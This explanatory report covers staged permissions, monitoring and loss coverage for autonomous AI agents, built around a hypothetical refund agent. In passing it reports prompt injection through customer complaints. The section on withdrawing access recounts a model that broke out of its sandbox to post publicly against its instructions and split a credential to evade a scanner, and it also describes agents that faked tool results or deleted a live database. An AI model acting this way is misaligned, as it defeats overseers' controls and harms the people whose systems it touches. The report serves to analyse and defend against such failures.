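# Graduated Trust and Coverage for Autonomous AI Agents

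## Why platforms extend permissions in stages, and who pays for mistakes now

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools that change things outside it. It can send an email, edit a database or issue a refund, whereas a chatbot would only write about doing so. A business that uses an agent has to decide how much the agent may do without asking, and somebody has to pay when it makes a mistake. Graduated trust means widening an agent's permissions step by step as evidence of its reliability accumulates, and narrowing them again when it fails. Coverage is a commitment, made in advance, to pay for defined losses that the agent causes.

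An agent consists of a language model, which works out what to do next, and a harness, the ordinary software that passes the model's tool calls to outside systems. The harness also manages the user interface and the agent's temporary storage, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026). Agents typically send all their tool calls through one shared point in the harness, so a business can record or block actions there regardless of what the model outputs.

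The provider builds or operates the agent and is responsible for its conduct. The platform is the business or service that grants the agent access and can widen, narrow or withdraw it. A retailer that builds its own agent is both. Otherwise, the retailer may buy an agent from a software vendor, which rents the underlying model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Each of these transactions has its own contract, and the contracts affect who bears the loss when an agent makes a costly mistake.

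### A refund agent, and two poor ways to run it

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's complaint, looks up the order, and decides whether to pay and how much. It handles 1,000 refunds a week, averaging $50, with a few reaching $2,000. An employee can check a refund before it goes out, at a cost of $1. With these invented figures, the agent pays out $50,000 a week, or about $2.6 million a year, and checking every refund would cost $1,000 a week, or 2% of the money paid out.

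Some errors will be ordinary, such as a misread order or a claim paid twice, and others will be caused deliberately. In an attack called prompt injection, a customer can plant text in a complaint that makes the agent follow the customer's instructions instead of the retailer's.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, says most teams either let an agent read everything and change nothing or give it full access. The post lists refunds among the tasks agents now perform. It offers no survey, and AWS sells the tools for the alternative it recommends, so "most" is a vendor's impression. The two policies are still easy to recognise, and both serve the retailer badly.

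With read-only access the refund agent can recommend a payment, but an employee must still open each case and pay it, so the retailer saves only some reading, however good the agent is. With full access the agent does this work itself, but the permission sets no limit on losses. If a fault or an attacker led the agent to pay $2,000 on every claim, a week's refunds would come to $2 million. The retailer's exposure, the largest loss that can occur before someone stops the agent, would depend on how quickly somebody noticed.

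A third policy would be to set permissions permanently at a sensible middle level, which is roughly how companies assign access rights to staff and ordinary software. AWS objects that this assumes consistent behaviour. An agent that was accurate one day can be wrong the next because somebody changed its prompt or updated the model. Permissions therefore have to be expanded or reduced as evidence comes in, which is why AWS's design moves agents through four tiers.

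There is also an argument for graduated trust based on demand. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that delegation often risks far more than the price of the service, as when a tax-filing agent's error leads to penalties and audits. It reasons from incentives that if users cannot bound the loss in advance, rational ones will give agents only low-stakes work, and adoption will slow. Many people evidently do not behave this way. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, James Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read its user's email and run commands on the user's machine, had more than 260,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by March 2026. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations, but an agent of this kind did delete the inbox of a director at Meta. Graduated trust can therefore help both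 users who are deterred by unbounded loss and those who do not anticipate it.

### Four levers

The retailer can adjust four things. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take, so it might be allowed to issue store credit but not cash. Caps limit the size of each refund and the total refunded per day. Review determines who checks the agent's actions, and whether they do so before or after the money is sent. Coverage determines who pays for whatever still goes wrong.

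A simple product shows how they differ. The expected weekly loss is

n × p × L × (1 − c)

where n is the number of refunds the agent may pay, p is the chance that any one of them is wrong, L is the average loss on a wrong refund, and c is the share of wrong refunds that review stops in time. Permissions lower n, and they lower p too if the retailer withholds the kinds of refund the agent handles worst. Caps hold down L. Review raises c.

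Coverage is not a factor in the product because it moves the loss to someone else without reducing it. Suppose the agent wrongly pays out $1,000 and the retailer's coverage has a deductible (the part the retailer bears first) of $200. The retailer bears $200 and the coverage provider pays $800, provided the coverage limit (the most the coverage will pay) is at least that high. Over time the retailer can expect to pay somewhat more in premiums than it gets back, since the premium normally includes a loading above expected loss for capital, administration and profit. In return, it gets protection from unusually large losses over a short period.

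That protection matters because losses cluster, and an expected value doesn't show this. A faulty update can cause errors in a whole day's refunds, even if the yearly average looked harmless until then.

Both research groups distinguish preventing a loss from deciding who bears it. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua and colleagues argue that because language models are inherently stochastic, no training procedure can eliminate failure, so there will always be some losses to allocate. The insurance paper starts from the safeguards already in use, such as approval requirements and sandboxes that restrict an agent's access to files and networks. Hua and colleagues call these safeguards important and ask what happens after they fail.

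The distinction is less clear in practice, because coverage changes behaviour, which in turn changes the loss. A provider that must pay for its agent's errors has a reason to build a better agent, which lowers p, while a retailer that knows it will be reimbursed has a reason to check less, which lowers c.

Human checks, caps and coverage can also substitute for one another. Assume that a wrong refund is wholly lost and that a human check catches every error. A $1 check on a $50 refund pays for itself only if more than one refund in 50 is wrong. For a $2,000 refund, the threshold is one in 2,000. The retailer therefore has good reason to check large refunds, approve small ones unchecked, and rely on caps and coverage for the errors it misses.

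### Who pays now

At present, the loss from an agent's mistake mostly falls on whoever let it act. *Quantifying Trust* states that in most deployments the user pays the fee up front and then bears the remaining risk. The large developers' contracts support this.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its models, limit each party's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They also exclude indirect damages, in which Anthropic includes lost profits, revenue and data. OpenAI set the same limit in its services agreement of May 2025, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's payment obligations. It accepted no liability for beta features.

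Hua and colleagues reported both ceilings from the 2025 versions, and both appear to still be in force. OpenAI's current agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the header archived by ConductAtlas, a service that keeps copies of companies' terms. The archived text repeats the exclusion of indirect damages word for word. The evidence for the ceiling itself is a little weaker, because ConductAtlas gives the twelve-month figure in a machine-written summary.

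Suppose the retailer pays $12,000 a year, another invented figure, for its agent on terms like these. Six wrong refunds of $2,000 would reach the ceiling, and a fault that spoiled two ordinary days of refunds would exceed it. The ceiling is based on what the customer pays for the software, so it does not rise when the software can move more money and cause larger losses.

A liability cap is also not a promise to pay up to that amount. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate, so a customer would first have to show that Anthropic was liable, in arbitration if informal talks failed. The parties could then dispute whether an overpaid refund is a direct loss or an excluded indirect one. By contrast, coverage in the sense used here means that someone has agreed in advance which losses to pay for.

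The same contracts make the customer responsible for review. Anthropic requires customers to judge where human review of outputs is appropriate. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, goes further and disclaims all liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for what happens when a customer accepts output or fails to review it. For agents, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, for oversight suited to the possible consequences, and for transactions. OpenAI directs users to raise payment errors with their bank or payment provider.

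The indemnities that both developers advertise cover third-party claims about intellectual property, so they don't help when an agent pays the wrong person. Under the May 2025 agreement, a vendor that built a refund agent on OpenAI's models agreed to indemnify OpenAI against other third-party claims relating to the vendor's application. The retailer using the agent has a contract only with the vendor and can claim only what the vendor's terms allow.

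None of this settles what is owed to people who signed no contract. Agents are not legal persons anywhere, and Li considers it beyond serious dispute that the law therefore attributes an agent's acts to its owner. Providers may also be liable. Li cites a California case in which a court let a discriminatory hiring claim proceed on the basis that both an employer and Workday, which supplied its screening software, could be directly liable. That ruling did not find anyone liable. Still, a liability cap agreed between a retailer and its vendor is a poor defence against a shopper who was not party to the agreement.

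A platform may also compensate a customer out of goodwill when the contract doesn't require it. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, Fortune (2025) reported. After the customer, Jason Lemkin, complained publicly, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV, "We'll refund him for the trouble." The refund was at Masad's discretion, and a customer who complained in private would have had no right to the same treatment.

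Hua and colleagues find three faults in recourse of this kind. It is slow and subjective because people have to review each case, the compensation may not match the loss, and the customer may depend on logs held by the provider facing the claim. The third fault is probably the hardest to fix, because the logs may be unreliable even when the provider is honest. After OpenAI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in 2026, the research organisation METR investigated and found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. That incident was extraordinary, and the figure does not estimate how often refund agents would do the same, but the finding is reason enough not to settle a claim on the agent's own account of what it did.

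The remaining option is the insurance a business already holds, which may neither name AI nor exclude it. A claim would then depend on general wording written without agents in mind. Li sorts some hypothetical losses under existing types of insurance. The loss falls under cyber insurance if an agent leaks its credentials while calling an outside service. If an agent sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant, the loss falls under errors and omissions insurance, which pays for mistakes in professional work.

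The refund agent's most common failure, overpaying a customer, does not fit well under either heading. The retailer has given away its own money, with no leak or break-in and no client suing it over bad professional work. Even where a policy plainly applies, Li considers the pricing unsettled because agents leave a thin audit trail and behave inconsistently.

A retailer that wants a better arrangement has to specify how much evidence should earn the agent wider permissions and how large a refund or a day's total may be. It also has to decide which refunds a person checks, and how much of a loss someone else has agreed to bear and at what price. This raises the questions of which parameters such a scheme needs, how changing one affects the rest, and whether the scheme is new. *Quantifying Trust* borrows openly from the performance bonds that building contractors post and the escrow in which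 online marketplaces hold buyers' money. But unlike a contractor, an AI agent can change overnight through a software update, and the same agent can work at thousands of sites at once.

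## Permission stages and the rules for moving between them

A permission stage sets which actions the agent may take and what role a person has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and acts. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

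Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and which tools it can use. An agent that runs calculations unattended all day has a lot of autonomy but very little power to do harm. A refund agent that can pay out thousands but has to ask each time has little autonomy but could do a lot of harm. A platform therefore has to choose both the tools and the human role at every stage.

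In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a way for their employer, ExxonMobil, to choose an AI system's permission level. Reviewers rate what the system can do, from C1 to C5, and that rating caps what the company may allow it to do, from A1 to A5. They start at that cap and lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

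The company keeps two working systems one level below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and finish the repairs alone (C4), but a person supervises it (A3) because a badly run repair job can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3) but only gives advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. These examples show how the company picked its levels, but they don't test whether it picked well.

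On this scale, a refund agent would recommend payments at A2, make them under supervision at A3, and make them alone within fixed limits at A4. The retailer might reasonably allow A4 for store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, and keep cash refunds at A3.

None of this specifies when the retailer should move the agent. Zheng and colleagues say an organisation may go from A2 to A3 "as infrastructure matures and operational confidence grows". *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages and makes progress depend on demonstrated reliability, but sets no threshold. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, but doesn't specify by how much. Two managers could accept any of these schemes and still disagree about whether to promote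 the agent. They need a rule that specifies what to measure, over how many cases, what result is good enough, who signs off, and when to move the agent back to an earlier stage.

### AWS's scores and tiers

AWS published a design in August 2026 that puts numbers on most of this. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

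A score based on accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency determines an agent's tier. Accuracy is how closely completed tasks match the expected outcomes. Safety means staying within boundaries and using only permitted tools, and consistency is how steady the agent's pattern of tool use is. Compliance means reasoning before acting and keeping to guardrails. Efficiency falls when the agent retries needlessly or wastes resources.

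| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list, with two tools visible |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

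Every new agent starts in T1, however well it did in testing. Under AWS's rule, promotion requires a score 5 points above the bottom of the new stage's range, which gives the entry scores in the table. An agent must reach 76 to enter T3, for example, and stays there until its score falls back to the bottom of the range. Without this margin, an agent whose score fluctuated between 70 and 72 would gain and lose permissions every few actions.

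A weighted average can hide a serious weakness. An agent with a safety score of zero and full marks elsewhere would still score 80, enough for T3. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum safety score, which the post doesn't specify, and an agent that falls below it loses its tier immediately.

Accuracy has no such protection. If the accuracy score is simply the percentage of refunds the agent gets right, an agent that gets four in ten wrong but is otherwise perfect scores 90, at the top of the "Trusted" range. Some of those errors would probably lower the safety score too, because AWS caps that score based on how often operators reject the agent's proposals. A 30% rejection rate, for example, caps safety at 70, but operators can reject only the proposals they see. A retailer using this template would want a minimum accuracy score as well.

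Detecting a prompt injection also demotes the agent immediately. As written, this rule means a customer can make the agent lose a tier by getting a known attack phrase into one of its tool calls, even if the agent never obeyed the phrase. The retailer's staff would then have more refunds to approve for a while, which is inconvenient but less harmful than leaving a compromised agent in place.

A busy agent can get through AWS's 50-action promotion window in a few hours, although AWS calls promotion slow because the score has to stay above the entry level for the whole window. The system scores every tool call, so if a refund takes three calls, 50 actions cover about 17 refunds. An agent handling 1,000 refunds a week around the clock would finish those in under three hours, and so few cases provide little evidence about rare errors. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems,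 instead recommends a minimum of three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, with an error rate below the tier's threshold and no critical errors. Any team member can demote the agent without formal approval.

The AWS score also has a coverage problem, because an agent in T1 can only read and list, so it earns permission to write based on how well it reads. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that evidence of analytical competence is not evidence that an agent can execute on its own. The retailer can learn little from a clean week of order lookups about whether the agent will pay the right amount.

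The design is stronger on enforcement. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's process, and checks each call against written policies. A policy that forbids an action overrides all policies that permit it, and the gateway refuses anything that no policy permits. Demoting an agent means restoring a policy that forbids the action. The gateway also leaves blocked tools off the list it shows the agent, so the agent is unlikely to try them. An operator can stop every tool call with a single policy, typically within seconds.

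When one agent hands work to another, AWS gives the request the lowest tier in the chain. If a T2 refund agent asks a T4 payments agent to send $2,000, the request is treated as T2, where a person has to approve high-risk actions. Without this rule, an agent could get around its own limits by asking a more trusted one to act. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that in long chains each agent may pass a harmful request along without questioning it. The lowest-tier rule restricts what such a request can achieve, even if no agent questions it.

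This pattern comes from a vendor, AWS, which offers the weights and boundaries as a starting template. The post reports no deployment results, so it provides no evidence of how often agents would move between tiers or whether they would move at the right time.

### The Digital Apprentice rule

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) attach permissions to individual skills instead of whole agents. For each skill, the agent first observes people at work. It then writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them. In the third stage, a person approves each output before it takes effect. In the fourth, the agent works independently and a person handles exceptions. A refund agent could handle late deliveries independently while still drafting decisions on damaged goods. Because the agent drafts the same decisions it would later make itself, the review record is direct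 evidence about whether to grant that permission. AWS's read-only starting stage does not provide this evidence.

Moving from observation to drafting takes only a person's authorisation. After that, Weber and Taneja divide the outputs into successive windows of equal size. Let ρ(t) be the share of outputs in window t that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a stage only if

ρ(t) < ρ(t − 3), and ρ(t) ≤ τ, and a person authorises the promotion

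where τ is the highest correction rate the business will accept. If the business has a validated way of scoring quality, a set share of the outputs must also clear a quality threshold. Demotion is automatic. It happens when the correction rate passes a separate limit, or when the agent's inputs look too unlike those it has handled before.

Suppose the retailer uses windows of 100 refunds and sets τ at 5%. An agent with correction rates of 12%, 9%, 6% and 4% meets both numerical conditions after the fourth window, because 4% is within the limit and lower than the 12% of three windows earlier. An agent with a rate of 0% in all four windows does not meet both, because its rate has not fallen. It could not qualify without first making a mistake, even with the manager's authorisation, because the rule requires every condition to hold.

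The same condition also distorts the results for agents that are good but not perfect. Suppose an agent's true error rate stays at 2% and reviewers correct every error. Chance alone will make a window of 100 better than the window three earlier about 40% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, that happens only about 9% of the time, so the better agent usually waits longer. A period of bad work even helps, because it raises the rate the agent later has to beat. Changing "lower than" to "no higher than" would let the faultless agent through and still hold back one that was getting worse. *HAIF* avoids the problem by requiring a low error rate without also requiring improvement.

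Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Once the agent works independently, a person sees only the exceptions, so the measured rate may fall even if the work gets worse. The correction limit is therefore least informative at the stage where the agent can do the most damage, and demotion has to rely on automated signals.

Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition on one collection of professional material, using one language model to write answers and another to grade them. When they shifted the topics, the average grade fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different method of producing answers brought it back to 0.957. This illustrates recovery from a change in the work, but the pilot had no significance tests. It also didn't test transitions between permission stages, since no agent gained or lost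 a stage.

### What the record belongs to

A platform also has to decide what it is trusting. If it trusts a model version, all the businesses using that version can pool their experience, so evidence builds up quickly. But for any one business, most of that evidence comes from other companies' prompts, tools and customers. A model that writes reliable code for one company may still misread another company's refund policy.

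The configured agent is a closer match. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate applies to one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment. The developer must renew it when any of these changes, though a minor change may get a quicker review. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar certificate that no other agent can use.

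Trusting an agent one skill at a time is more precise still. *Soei* (2026) does this for coding agents, granting each permission level for a class of tasks once the agent passes the corresponding tests. However, dividing the evidence by skill leaves less for each one. If damaged goods account for 1% of the retailer's 1,000 weekly refunds, the agent needs five weeks to build up 50 cases. The retailer could shorten the wait by combining rare kinds of refund, but good results on one kind could then hide errors on another.

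A provider's reputation is useful mainly when an agent has no record yet. It is a weak guide to any particular version, since a careful company can still ship a bad update.

In *Knowledge Activation*, Bakal (2026) instead suggests tying an agent's autonomy to how much of its work automatic checks cover, which requires no track record. For example, a script could confirm that a refund matches an order, that the customer hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. The script works equally well after the model changes. It can't judge whether a photograph shows a broken lamp, though, so the parts of the job that call for judgement would still need a track record or a reviewer. Bakal reports a deployment at Yahoo, but his survey of 67 engineers measured their experience of the system and did not test this approach to granting autonomy.

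For refunds, the most useful unit is probably the configured agent on one kind of refund, with scripts checking whatever they can.

### What an update should reset

After an update, an agent's record may no longer describe how it behaves. *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires the business to suspend the agent immediately when a new model version is released, discard the monitoring baseline, and reinstate the agent only after a new validation. The business's ordinary change procedures would not catch the release because it happens at another company.

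AWS is more lenient. A change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers tests that include simulated attacks, and one unauthorised tool call in an attack test blocks the release. The post doesn't mention resetting the score. A new version that passed would apparently inherit its predecessor's tier, and after its first ten actions, 40 of the 50 actions in the window would still be the old version's. If the provider changed the model but the configuration stayed the same, the tests might not run at all.

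If every change, even correcting a typo in a greeting, sent the refund agent back to probation, the retailer would put off small changes, including security fixes. But if no change triggered a reset, a provider could earn a high tier with an expensive model and then swap in a cheap one.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical systems, recommends basing the evaluation of an update on what has changed. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to core behaviour or physical authority may call for a renewed evaluation. A better average benchmark score is not enough to justify releasing an update.

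A new greeting for the refund agent would need a quick test but no reset. A new tool for cash payments would reset the agent's record on cash refunds but not on store credit. A new model would reset the evidence for every kind of refund, and the agent would return to supervised drafts while staff replayed past cases, especially those that earlier versions got wrong. Replays can shorten the supervised period, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats sandbox evidence as specific to the sandbox, so the new version would still need some supervised work on live refunds. The retailer should keep the old failures on file because the new version may still have the same faults.

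Evidence can also go out of date even when the agent hasn't changed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes that companies migrate databases, change data exchange formats, and update tool libraries. A retailer that rewrote its returns policy would also have outdated evidence. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* therefore sets a maximum age for its certificates.

### Withdrawing access and restoring part of it

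OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a case in which the company took access away and later restored some of it. The company says it had allowed limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. During one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the public submission.

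In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when its program ran, so that the scanner never processed the complete credential.

OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions over long runs. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and it gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low-severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and,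 several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

The account is OpenAI's own and gives no catch rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the company was right to restore access. Its method is still a useful model for demotion rules. OpenAI based the tests for restoring access on the failures themselves and had a new monitor in place when access resumed. Under AWS's scoring, an agent could regain its tier by completing 50 ordinary actions without ever facing the same situation again. The split credential is also a problem for any system that scores one action at a time, because each step may look acceptable alone.

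Withdrawing access did not undo the effects of the public submission either. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, several of which set records.

### Staging access by user

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them. A hospital's security team and a criminal might ask for that help in the same words, so the risk of helping depends heavily on who is asking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers, then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher-risk.

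Membership depends on the user's credentials. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations among the controls. A higher tier, Daybreak Red, gives access to specialised models that refuse far less often. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced cybersecurity requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% under Daybreak Red, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a successor in November 2026, also through Daybreak.

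Access still depends partly on the model's conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would watch how Astra performed among the testers and widen access once it was confident the model had "the right calibration". Like the taxonomies, this condition has no numerical threshold.

Checking the user also doesn't stop an agent from exceeding an honest user's instructions, and OpenAI separately urges Daybreak customers to turn on automatic review of risky actions. The retailer could likewise combine the two approaches, for example by letting the agent pay refunds to long-standing customers automatically and sending claims from new accounts to staff. That would reduce fraud, but the agent could still misread a loyal customer's order and get the refund wrong.

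## How much a clean record proves

An agent that completes 50 refunds without an error has filled AWS's scoring window, but the retailer has learned little about rare errors. An agent that gets one refund in 100 wrong would still have about a 60% chance of completing 50 without an error (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

### The bound for a run with no failures

Suppose every refund has the same chance p of being wrong, and errors occur independently. The chance of n correct refunds in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A high error rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so the retailer can reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value it can't reject satisfies

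(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The table applies the exact formula to a refund agent that works around the clock and handles 1,000 refunds a week.

| Clean refunds | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate gets this far |
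|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Under 2 hours | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | About 8 hours | 61% |
| 299 | 1% | About 2 days | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 week | 0.004% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30 weeks | Practically zero |

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply this bound to agents that run commands on a user's computer. Both work for Pheo, which makes the permission gate they describe. They criticise the common rule of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals, because an agent that gets a quarter of its actions wrong can have the same record as a flawless one. Ten clean approvals leave a failure rate as high as 25.9% possible. The chance that the eleventh action fails is a separate figure, 1 in 12 (8.3%) if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand.

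"Graduated Trust and Coverage for Autonomous AI Agents" proposes that each business choose the failure rate it can tolerate and calculate the required number of clean approvals from that rate. A 5% tolerance requires 59 clean approvals, a 2% tolerance 149 and a 0.5% tolerance 598. Actions such as deleting a code repository or changing access rights would never qualify, because a clean record doesn't make the damage reversible.

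A low failure rate per action can still produce regular errors. Taneja and Weber calculate that 1,000 unattended actions at a 0.5% failure rate would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the refund agent would make about five errors a year.

### Errors and early stopping

A trial can continue after one error, but it needs more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates learned control policies, calculates that ruling out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails and 77 if one does. Meeting the refund agent's target of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 refunds with no errors, or about 47,000 with one.

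These figures assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team stops at 45 runs if the agent hasn't failed, but continues to 77 if it has failed once. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would pass about 14.5% of the time, rather than the intended 10%, because it gets two chances to pass. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a looser habit, in which a team watches a reliability dashboard and ships when the number looks good enough.

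Restarting the count after every error is worse. Taneja and Weber's scheme does this, and they treat it as a burden on reviewers, because an agent with a 5% failure rate needs 392 approvals on average to reach 59 clean ones in a row. But that agent will eventually qualify. The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt and does not hold if the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. With a threshold of 50 clean refunds in a row, an agent with a 1% failure rate qualifies after about 65 refunds on average.

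A sequential test solves this with a running score that staff can check at any time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) uses one that compares an acceptable failure rate with a rate to rule out. If the retailer sets these at 0.1% and 1%, each correct refund adds ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009, to the score, and each wrong one subtracts ln(0.01/0.001), or about 2.3. The agent qualifies when the score reaches ln(1/0.05), or about 3.

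A faultless agent would need 332 refunds to qualify, compared with 299 in the table, and each error would add about 254 more refunds. An agent that gets 1% or more of its refunds wrong would have at most a 5% chance of ever qualifying, however long the trial ran. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops related tests for auditors who also use earlier results to choose their next cases.

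A pass on a sequential test is permanent because it records that the evidence once reached the threshold. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports a check in which a process kept its certificate through 340 consecutive failures, as expected from the mathematics. A platform therefore needs a separate rule for demoting agents.

Testing many skills at once also produces more wrong promotions. Taneja and Weber warn that a business running 100 separate tests at 95% confidence should expect about five wrong promotions. That is the worst case, in which all 100 skills have failure rates right at the limit and each gets one attempt at its test. If most skills fail much less often than the limit allows, there will be fewer mistakes, but the business can't know this beforehand.

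### Lessons from aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same arithmetic long before AI agents. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered aircraft software that must fail no more than once in a billion hours. To support that rate, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone could not establish such a rate before the software went into service.

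Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, without strong prior evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running as long again. After a clean week of 1,000 refunds, the refund agent would have roughly a 50% chance of a second clean week.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) reaches a similar figure for ordinary programs, finding that it takes about three billion runs to show by sampling alone that a failure rate is below one in a billion. It reduces that number by analysing the program's code mathematically. If the analysis establishes whether the program fails for all but a billionth of possible inputs, weighted by how likely they are, no more sampling is needed. A retailer could analyse parts of the refund system this way, such as the script that compares the payment with the order total, but it would still need to test the language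 model's judgement about a photograph of a broken lamp.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the bound to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers and regulators would need evidence besides test driving. The refund agent is easier to test, because it acts far more often than fatal crashes occur and a wrong refund loses money instead of lives.

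Bayesian methods can shorten a trial by counting evidence from before it began. Suppose replays of old cases have made the retailer 80% sure that its agent gets 1 in 10,000 refunds wrong, and it thinks the rate is otherwise 1%. Each clean refund multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.9999/0.99, so after 157 of them the retailer would be 95% sure of it.

A test of 157 refunds is far smaller than one of 30,000, but most of the reduction comes from assuming that only two failure rates are possible. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, ten times the target, would also complete 157 refunds without a failure about 85% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini had the same difficulty with aircraft software, because a modest test can support a very strong claim only if there were already very strong grounds for it. A retailer using prior evidence should at least check how much its conclusion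 changes under a less favourable starting belief.

### When the assumptions fail

The bound applies to the mix of refunds the agent handled. Suppose five of the 1,000 weekly refunds are close to $2,000. After a clean week, the bound is 0.3% for all refunds but 45% for the large ones, because there were only five of them. Bringing that down to 1% would take more than a year of clean weeks. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents work through different network interfaces, likewise plans a few hundred clean runs for each condition it tests before claiming a damage rate below 1%.

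A promotion often gives the agent cases that were rare or missing at the earlier stage. If staff handled every large refund while the agent was on probation, its clean record is not evidence of how it would handle large refunds. A new model or prompt also breaks the assumption of a constant failure rate, which is why evidence is reset after updates.

Review can also distort the record. Taneja and Weber point out that their system counts actions a person approved, then removes that person when the agent is promoted. If reviewers kept rejecting bad actions and restarting the count, the eventual clean run reflects their work as well as the agent's. Taneja and Weber know of no way to correct for this using the approval record alone.

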